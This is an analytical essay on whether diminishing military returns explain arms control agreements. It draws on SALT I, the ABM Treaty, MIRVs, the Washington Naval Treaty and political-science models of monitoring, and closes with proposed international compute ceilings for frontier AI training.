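Before SALT, American presidents and congressional leaders openly aimed for nuclear superiority. Michael Krepon explains in *Sufficiency* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that the Soviets would never accept American superiority in a negotiation, but American hawks would object if Nixon gave up the goal. The phrase "strategic sufficiency" might satisfy both.

Nixon defined it in National Security Decision Memorandum 16, which appears in the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969). The United States should have:

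1. enough ability to retaliate that it could be highly confident of deterring an all-out surprise attack;
2. forces that gave the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
3. the ability to keep the Soviets from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than they would suffer themselves;
4. defenses that kept the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

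The retaliation criterion resembles McNamara's assured destruction. A country meets it by being able to inflict a fixed amount of damage, however many people the other side could kill. The criterion on deaths and industrial damage instead compares American losses with Soviet ones. If the Soviets become able to kill more Americans, the United States falls short even though its own forces are as destructive as before.

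By McNamara's 1964 estimates, the United States needed to deliver about 330 one-megaton warheads to kill a quarter of the Soviet population, while 100 Soviet ten-megaton warheads would kill 42 percent of Americans, or about 84 million people at the 1969 population of 200 million. To kill as many Soviet citizens, the United States would have had to deliver more than 600 warheads. Any increase in the Soviet force would have raised that number again, but killing a quarter of the Soviet population would still have taken about 330.

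So Nixon's sufficiency was partly relative, and planners could not use it to decide when to stop. It may have been no use to them at all. Asked what the term meant, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and, beyond that, meant nothing.

### Why the freeze came in 1972

McNamara's analysts had calculated the damage curve by 1964, and the Johnson administration proposed a freeze that year. The Soviets rejected it because it would have made American superiority permanent. Johnson tried again in 1967, when he met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Each time Johnson brought up strategic weapons, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject.

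By 1972 the Soviet arsenal had grown, though the damage curve had hardly changed. A White House analyst put the number of Soviet land-based launchers at 900 in 1968, and it grew by about 700 over the next four years. Kieninger writes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had reached parity. The Defense Department likewise says the Nixon administration decided to enter the talks because the two sides had reached parity, which it defines as each side's ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage.

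By that definition, parity is sufficiency on both sides, so the two explanations are hard to separate. If Soviet leaders only wanted to be able to retaliate, it is not obvious why they built so many more launchers than the United States. They may have wanted insurance against a first strike, or to be ahead. The archives can show whether Washington thought it had enough, but too few Soviet documents are available to show whether Moscow did.

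On the American side, money and domestic politics mattered at least as much as diminishing returns from additional weapons. Kieninger quotes the historian Francis Gavin's view that, after two decades of Cold War spending and years of failing war in Southeast Asia, Americans were unwilling to support a faster arms race. The United States was building no land-based launchers at signing, so the freeze did not halt any American construction. Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary for congressional relations, worried that the public would find this hard to accept. Officials could say that the Soviets had more launchers because they had been building them, but he expected most people to ask why the United States hadn't been.

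Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, made the clearest statement that additional weapons had lost their value. In June 1972, he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries had begun to find that more power did not necessarily bring more "usable political strength". This is very close to the argument from diminishing returns. However, he was defending agreements that Nixon had already signed. In the same briefing, he assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads and that it had "a significant advantage" in a competition confined to technology.

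In private, Nixon showed little sign of thinking that the United States had enough. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," he told Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff in August 1971. About two weeks before the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT. He repeatedly considered giving up the agreements and the summit to avoid humiliation in Vietnam.

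Satellites helped determine what the two sides limited. Each country could photograph the other's silos and submarines from space, and the Interim Agreement banned interfering with the satellites or deliberately concealing launchers. The agreement therefore needed no inspectors on the ground, whom the Soviets regarded as spies. John McCloy, a veteran adviser on disarmament, recalled that American officials and members of Congress had also been reluctant to allow inspections at home, but never had to say so because Moscow always refused first. Launchers were therefore the easiest thing to limit, though not necessarily the most important.

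Sufficiency contributed most before the talks began. McNamara's damage calculations helped him resist demands for thousands more missiles, and the resulting American halt gave the Soviets a fixed number to match. Once they had matched it, a freeze no longer required them to accept inferiority. This process took most of a decade and depended on the leading side letting its rival catch up.

### The search for advantage

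In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that American leaders used arms control to compete. The Soviets were good at building large missiles in large numbers, while the United States was better at electronics and precision manufacturing. A ceiling on launchers kept the Soviets from offsetting American accuracy with more missiles. Laird told Nixon that, under the agreement, the United States could "still keep ahead" by making Minuteman more accurate at a very small price.

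Kissinger had hoped for something similar from the start. In a May 1969 memo to Nixon, quoted in Maurer's longer study, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he described an agreement that would preserve equality "at worst" and an American edge "at best".

The same study describes how these hopes affected the ABM talks. Nixon's missile defense, Safeguard, was to have 12 sites across the United States. In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 over its first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. Laird and Packard, who had wanted the whole system, concluded that Congress would not pay for it soon. They then supported a treaty that would limit the Soviets to roughly the number of sites Congress had approved, which was two. When the Senate seemed more willing to fund defenses for missile fields, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. They later proposed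 thousands of interceptors next to American silos, with the Soviets still limited to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

For most of this period, Laird and Packard thought the United States had too little missile defense. They supported a low ceiling because without one there would be a race, which they expected Congress to make them lose. Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief SALT negotiator, wanted a low ceiling because he thought missile defenses were dangerous no matter which country had them. Evidently, a government can agree to a limit even when its officials support it for different reasons.

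The military also wanted compensation. According to July 1972 Senate testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), Laird and the Joint Chiefs accepted the agreements only on condition of vigorous research, modernization of the forces that the agreements permitted, and funding for a new bomber and a new missile submarine. The freeze was easier for them to accept because it left so much room to improve those forces.

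This explanation fits the terms of the agreements better than sufficiency does, but it also has a weakness. An agreement cannot give both sides an overall lead, so at least one side must have misjudged its prospects or valued something else in the bargain. The Soviets got more launchers and kept their larger missiles, while the Americans kept their lead in warheads, so each may have thought it had the better deal.

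### How MIRVs got around the freeze

The American lead in warheads came from MIRVs. Johnson had approved their development in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defenses, because a missile that releases several warheads gives the defender more to shoot down. MIRVs also added firepower cheaply, since they needed no new silos.

A ban on MIRVs would have had to come early, because satellites and radar could monitor flight tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried. The United States held its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Within days, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks Johnson had planned fell through. By June 1969, the United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times and scheduled another 21 tests for the following year.

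That spring, Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defenses. He argued that each already had enough launchers to retaliate after a first strike, and that neither was trying to gain the ability to disarm the other. His position relied more directly on sufficiency than any other in the American debate.

Smith also warned Kissinger on 17 July 1969 that a narrower agreement would leave weapons unrestricted and "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. He said the negotiators might then fool themselves that they had accomplished something. He added that a broad ban would make cheating easier to notice, because any new missile activity would be suspicious.

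His agency had estimated how many American silos the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, could destroy. It expected that by 1978 each missile could carry eight MIRVs, so 400 of them could deliver 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 silos. If each warhead had an independent 70 percent chance of destroying its target, only about 28 silos (0.3³, or 2.7 percent) would survive. With one warhead each, the same 400 missiles could destroy only about 280 silos, leaving more than 770.

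The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium on testing would mean trusting "an unpredictable adversary". Officials agreed that satellites could not verify a ban on deploying MIRVs, though Kissinger questioned whether a ban on testing needed inspectors too. Nixon did not let Smith put his proposal to the Soviets.

In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the White House offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, on condition of on-site inspection. The United States, which was well ahead in testing, could still have produced them. The Soviets, who had not begun testing, replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests and required no inspectors. Each side's offer allowed the activity that mattered most to that side. Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer so that Moscow would refuse it.

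No one knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's complete package in 1969. He had heard that lower-level Soviet officials thought a test ban could come quickly, but he suspected this was idle talk. By the summer of 1970 the United States had finished its MIRV tests, so a ban only on testing would have left the Soviets permanently behind.

The Interim Agreement therefore capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries could add warheads without violating it. With one warhead each, the 1,710 American missiles could have struck at most 1,710 separate targets. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, counted about 5,900 warheads for the same number of missiles, an average of three and a half on each, and 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force,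 or about one for every American land-based missile every two years.

Kissinger soon regretted leaving MIRVs out. In March 1973, he said the United States would face "an unbelievable strategic problem" without limits on Soviet MIRVs. That May he proposed that the Soviets stop testing land-based MIRVs while the United States kept those it had. Brezhnev flatly refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him.

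In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford provisionally agreed in Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Even this limit was loose, since each side could have had 10,560 warheads on those 1,320 alone if each carried eight.

Both Kieninger and the Defense Department argue that SALT I made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs unrestricted. This is hard to establish, because the American MIRV program began seven years before the agreement and the CIA had detected signs of a Soviet one by 1969. The freeze also prevented some growth. Soviet land-based launchers increased by about 90 a year between 1970 and 1972, and another five years at that pace would have added 450, many of which could have carried MIRVs. Still, the ceiling on launchers did not stop either side from gaining the ability to hit more targets.

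### Why limits on defenses mattered

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. It banned defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, as well as interceptors with several independently guided warheads. Unlike the Interim Agreement, it had no end date. The limits were much stricter than Kissinger originally had in mind, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

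These limits were necessary to keep the damage curve flat. Suppose a planner needs 400 warheads to get through to Soviet cities, and each interceptor stops one. The planner needs 600 warheads if the Soviets have 200 interceptors, and 2,400 if they have 2,000. Every new interceptor makes another warhead worth having, even if the cities and the damage the planner wants to do have not changed. The State Department (1972) gave Nixon a similar reason for the treaty, telling him that limits on defenses would help curb competition in offensive weapons.

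If each of the 200 interceptors the treaty allowed the Soviet Union had destroyed one warhead, the United States would have lost only 3 percent of Haig's 5,900. A Soviet planner could have made a similar calculation. The treaty thus protected each country's ability to retaliate, so the argument that more missiles would add little still held.

The negotiators also had to stop either side from preparing a defense that could be expanded quickly. Kissinger had pointed out in 1969 that radars take longer to build than interceptors, so a country that already had the radars could deploy the rest fairly fast. The treaty therefore restricted the number, location and power of radars and banned any "base" for a nationwide defense. Limiting the part that was slowest to build gave each side more warning if the other decided to break out of the treaty.

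The treaty is a good test of how much sufficiency guided American policy. Washington had justified MIRVs largely as a way to get through Soviet missile defenses, and in 1969 Smith argued that a freeze on those defenses would remove the need for MIRVs. In 1972 Nixon got a strict limit on Soviet defenses for as long as the treaty lasted, but he kept the MIRVs. That decision made much more sense for a government that also wanted a margin over its rival than for one that wanted only to be sure it could retaliate.

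### Numerical limits since 1972

Later agreements tried to close the gap that MIRVs had opened. Negotiators turned the Vladivostok ceilings into the SALT II treaty, which Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed in 1979. Maurer recounts that it foundered in the Senate, where conservatives complained that it didn't limit the size of Soviet missiles. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, required the Soviets to dismantle half of their heaviest land-based missiles. It also capped warheads and allowed on-site inspections, which Moscow had refused to consider in 1969.

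The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defenses against smaller nuclear powers. It withdrew under a clause that officials in the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff had insisted on 30 years earlier, over Soviet objections.

In 2010, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was about a quarter of the American total that Haig had counted in 1972. The Cold War had ended in the meantime and each government had less to fear from the other, but the number of warheads needed to destroy a city had not fallen.

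Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, after invading Ukraine. It stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep observing them. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and his administration wanted any future limits to include China, whose arsenal was growing quickly. Days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

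As a result, each country's restraint depended on what it believed the other was doing, with no inspectors to check. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer warheads than they could hold, so either country could exceed the old warhead limit without building new launchers.

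## Comparisons across arms agreements

The SALT agreements followed a plateau in the damage curve, but one case can't establish that plateaus generally lead to agreements. Political scientists who have compared many other arms races mostly explain arms control by monitoring and politics. Few consider whether returns were diminishing, so readers have to judge that from the history of each case.

### Why rivals seldom agree to limits

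The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree on the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual answer is that they fear secret cheating. A state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everything, so the usual answer doesn't explain why states refuse inspections.

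In their model, two states bargain over something they both want, such as territory. State B can pay to develop new arms, which may or may not work. If they work, state A will have to offer B a better settlement. To prevent this, A can attack B, impose sanctions or build more arms itself, all of which are costly. Alternatively, the two can agree that B will not arm and that A will give it a more generous settlement in return. If A catches B cheating, B loses this reward.

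An arms agreement between two states, A and B, has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B won't risk it. If spies and satellites aren't good enough, B has to admit inspectors or otherwise open itself to monitoring. But the monitoring must not reveal so much about B's defenses that A would do better to break the deal and use the information against B. If all monitoring thorough enough for A is too dangerous for B, they can't reach an agreement.

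Diminishing returns enter the model through B's temptation to cheat. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating. S is the most A can offer, which is the cost of arming and conflict that the deal saves. A always notices if B succeeds in arming, and it detects a failed attempt with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the future. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. B can expect W once it has armed, and V if A catches and punishes it.

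If more weapons would barely improve B's position, W − V is small and B has little reason to cheat. For example, suppose that an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, that the deal saves 20, and that discounting is negligible. The condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ −1 + 0.1(W − V), which gives these results:

| Gain from arming successfully (W − V) | Chance of detecting a failed attempt that a deal requires |
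|---|---|
| 10 or less | None, because B has no reason to arm |
| 30 | None |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 94% |

A partial plateau in returns to compute makes a deal to limit frontier AI easier to keep. A complete plateau would make the deal unnecessary, and Coe and Vaynman exclude that case because a state that gains nothing from arming won't arm.

The example holds the savings from a deal constant, but flatter returns could reduce them too. A might tolerate a small shift in power instead of responding to it, which would leave less conflict for a deal to prevent. The model therefore doesn't imply that flatter returns always make an agreement more likely.

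Where the parties set the limit on the curve also matters. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. By McNamara's 1964 damage table, an attacker that had promised to have no warheads but secretly delivered 100 could kill 25 million people. An attacker that delivered 100 more than its limit of 800 would kill about 4 million more people than if it had kept to the limit.

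States could agree to limits on frontier AI even if returns to compute don't plateau. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that made a deal work, however great the temptation to cheat.

### Tests in Iraq and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries.

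Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and would have benefited from proving it. But inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide. The first few weapons would have greatly increased Iraq's power, so returns were far from flat. But Coe and Vaynman blame the failure to reach a deal on the danger that inspections posed to Saddam. In their account, even a strong temptation to cheat would not have prevented a deal if inspections had been safe for him.

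The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a useful comparison because they failed once before succeeding. These missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the round that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

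When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans devised narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In December 1987, the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

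Even here, diminishing returns may have made agreement easier, because both countries could already destroy each other with longer-range weapons. But that was also true in 1983, when the earlier round of talks collapsed, so it can't explain why the later round succeeded.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how easily each could be monitored. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and conscription let countries expand their armies fast, so limits on either would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they might have discovered how low its military stocks were, which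 the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

By 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning ever larger capital ships, the term for battleships and the faster but less heavily armored battlecruisers. On 6 February 1922, they joined France and Italy in signing the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty. It set these limits on the tonnage that each could eventually have:

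| | Capital ships, tons | Share of the American limit | Number of ships at the maximum size | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 5 | 60,000 |

The five countries abandoned their building programs and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to start any new capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace ships that were 20 years old, but no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the tonnage to be scrapped, including unfinished ships, at more than 1.6 million. This was nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons the five countries could keep.

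When the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, some officers already thought the battleship was obsolete. In July 1921, American aircraft had sunk a captured German battleship, the *Ostfriesland*, in a bombing test. The treaty let countries add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship to protect it from aircraft and submarines. But most admirals still considered battleships the core of a fleet.

The hard bargaining over individual ships suggests that governments agreed with the admirals that one more battleship was valuable. Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship. In return, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans got to finish two more battleships and the British got to build two new ones.

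Japanese planners had an idea of how large a fleet was enough, but it depended on the size of the American fleet. They wanted 70 percent of American strength because they believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the Americans would have 1.4 times Japan's tonnage, and at 60 percent, 1.7 times. For Japan, the difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships. By this standard, Japan would need seven more battleships for every ten the Americans added, so there was no fleet size at which the race would naturally end.

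Cost was a better reason for Japan to accept a ceiling. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the talks with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 percent of its GDP. A race without limits would probably have left Japan with much less than 60 percent of American strength. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Both countries could therefore gain from a ceiling even though each still valued additional battleships.

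The Washington Naval Treaty redirected naval competition almost immediately. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so navies built many cruisers of that size. It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, which the negotiators still regarded as experimental, but the cap left plenty of room to build. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two unfinished capital ships into *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Carriers below 10,000 tons didn't count toward the cap, so Japan designed *Ryujo* to stay under that size.

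The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London, closed some of these gaps. It extended the pause in battleship building through 1936 and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended in 1936. *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

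The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships shortly before they lost their importance. They lost it because aircraft could sink them, not because navies had reached a plateau where another battleship made no difference. Few governments foresaw this decline in 1922, so it can't explain why they signed. Limiting battleships also freed money and hulls for aircraft carriers, which had much more room for improvement.

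### Which weapons states have limited

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied a much larger set of cases, covering 24 military technologies. They split technologies whose characteristics changed over time into separate periods, which gave 29 episodes, and classified each episode by two features.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, how countries develop and deploy the technology, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships by sight, for example, but many military drones look like civilian models. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Wide integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who sees the technology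 may learn about many other weapons or products.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone". They put five episodes there, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. Only one of the five, modern biological weapons, led to an agreement, and that agreement had no system for checking compliance. They find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes and moderate support in one, while five neither support nor contradict it.

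States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the other 11. How widely a technology was used made less difference. States agreed to limits in 17 of the 21 episodes with widely used technologies and in five of the eight with niche ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Wide use seems to have had more influence on the form of agreements. For eight widely used but distinguishable technologies, including warships, states relied on their own intelligence instead of inspections.

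The same nuclear plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and satellites can't determine which it is making, so verification requires very intrusive inspections. States can tolerate them because nuclear plants are usually isolated from other military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets but did not mention any risk to the country's other forces.

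Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would reveal too much. Further talks later in the decade also failed.

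Vaynman and Volpe did not record whether returns were flattening in any episode, so their data cannot be used to test for a plateau directly. But technologies varied a great deal in how easy they were to limit, for reasons unrelated to the value of having more of them. A plateau might therefore not be enough to produce a treaty if the technology is hard to monitor, and might not be needed if monitoring is easy.

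### Politics and timing

Military value and ease of monitoring often change too slowly to fully explain why talks succeed or fail within a few years. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) points to domestic politics, arguing that agreements become more likely when a change of leader, unrest or another upheaval makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

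A simple example shows how greater uncertainty about a rival could make an agreement possible. Suppose a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 8 if the rival cheats and monitoring soon reveals it. If the state is 90 percent sure that the rival will cheat, it can expect to lose 6.2. If a new leader takes over the rival and the state now thinks cheating and compliance equally likely, it can expect to gain 1. Without monitoring, the state might lose 30 from undetected cheating, and its expected loss at the same even odds would be 10. Rivals in this position therefore sign only with strict monitoring. Friendlier states, which previously relied on informal restraint, respond to new doubts by writing that restraint into a formal agreement with light monitoring.

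Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, from which the book developed, tested this on agreements made between 1816 and 2007. After controlling for other causes, it found that leadership changes and public unrest each made agreements more likely. The INF Treaty fits the pattern. At a meeting with President Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

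A change of leaders could explain why an agreement comes at one time and not another when additional missiles already add little damage, since new leaders don't change how much damage another missile can do. But leaders change often and agreements are rare, so even though the theory identifies when an agreement is more likely, most changes of leadership don't lead to one.

The American experience before SALT shows that diminishing returns can persist for years without producing a limit. Cameron (2020) writes in *What History Can Teach* that President Kennedy had recognized by 1963 that nuclear superiority was losing its military value, but it took nine more years to freeze missile launchers. The United States kept improving its forces throughout, partly to reassure allies, for whom American superiority had political value regardless of how much additional damage it allowed the United States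 to inflict.

The superpowers reached other agreements in those years, but for different reasons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 helped settle whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop their spread more generally. McNamara told the Senate that the test ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at the underground tests the treaty still allowed.

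*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) contrasts the superpowers, which negotiated arms limits, with 19th-century Britain and France, which competed at sea but never negotiated any. It considers how each pair compared forces, how well they gathered intelligence and whether they connected the arms race to their wider diplomacy, and finds that only the last explains the difference. It also quotes the SALT negotiator Gerard Smith, who thought the most likely result of the technology race was "stalemate" and that only politics could end it. Smith's view is close to the argument from diminishing returns. But the article notes that rapid technical change can also discourage talks, because neither side knows what its existing weapons are worth.

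Other nuclear rivals have not agreed to limits as the superpowers did. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, compared pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949. India and Pakistan had roughly equal nuclear capabilities but had agreed only on confidence-building measures, while both kept expanding and improving their arsenals. The United States and China had barely discussed limits officially. Bonin concludes that the balance of forces matters in combination with how hostile the rivals are and how similarly they think about the purpose of nuclear weapons.

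### Too few cases for a rule

The table brings the main cases together. Its judgments about returns are rough, because nobody calculated a damage curve for most of these weapons.

| Case | Were returns flattening? | Agreement? | Where competition went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | No | Yes | Cruisers and aircraft carriers |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | No general limits | It continued in the same forces |
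| Long-range missiles, 1964–1972 | Yes against cities, no against enemy missiles | Not in 1964, but in 1972 | MIRVs and accuracy |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–1989 | No clear sign | No | It continued in the same weapons |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–1987 | Little change between the two rounds | Not in 1983, but in 1987 | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal |
| India and Pakistan since 1998 | Unclear | Only confidence-building measures | Larger and better arsenals |

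A plateau is neither necessary for an agreement nor enough to produce one quickly, because rivals have limited weapons without a plateau and have gone years without an agreement despite one. A plateau could still make agreement more likely, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from these cases. The only clear plateau among them is in the damage long-range missiles could do to cities.

More cases of the same kind would help only if there were many of them. Suppose rivals agree to limits in 30 percent of arms races without a plateau and in 50 percent of those with one. A researcher would need about 93 arms races of each type to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, and there probably haven't been that many well-documented plateaus.

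Comparisons based on lists of agreements or failed negotiations could also underestimate how often plateaus in returns lead to restraint, even if they are right that plateaus seldom lead to treaties. If returns flatten completely, states may stop building without a treaty, as the United States did with its land-based missiles in the 1960s. Neither kind of list includes such cases.

Vaynman and Volpe's count of agreements includes limits that the winners of wars imposed on the losers, which are not evidence about voluntary restraint. The 29 episodes are also not independent tests, because one treaty can count for several technologies. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, covered both combat aircraft and armored vehicles.

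Even the best-documented cases can be explained in several ways. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites explain why SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze proposal had failed. Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that Soviet military missiles had moved into silos and no longer resembled the rockets used for space launches. Both changes happened in the same few years, as did the Soviet Union's rise to parity. The INF Treaty likewise fits both a theory about better-designed inspections and one about uncertainty over new leaders. Without a case in which only one of these things changed, historians can't tell how much each contributed.

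Applying these patterns to new technologies adds more uncertainty. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because its software looks much like civilian software and will be used almost everywhere. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. But their dataset covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and explicitly excludes components such as microprocessors, so it contains no precedent for a limit on chips. Inspectors might be able to count chips even if they couldn't tell what the software was for.

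## Proposed AI limits and who would accept them

No past agreement limited anything quite like a computer chip, but several groups have drafted agreements that would restrain AI by limiting compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals in July 2026. Four specify a compute ceiling, and the other four deal with verification without specifying one.

### Four proposed ceilings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest ceiling, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*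 (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP and also limit how fast hardware may calculate.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Approval or license for runs above | Ban on processing speeds above | Monitoring or license for speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
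| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

One H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the two speed limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A developer would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but would need more than three years at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the speed limit applies to all the hardware behind a single run, *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its training ceiling suggests, because a six-month run could use at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

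The ceilings also differ in whether they would stop what developers already do. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. If they keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 10²⁷ around the middle of 2027, so the two highest ceilings would mostly block future runs. A ceiling of 10²⁴ is at most a hundredth of the current frontier, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025.

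### One draft in detail

*An International Agreement* gives the clearest idea of what a full treaty might contain. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could later join. A technical body under the council, headed by a director-general, would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

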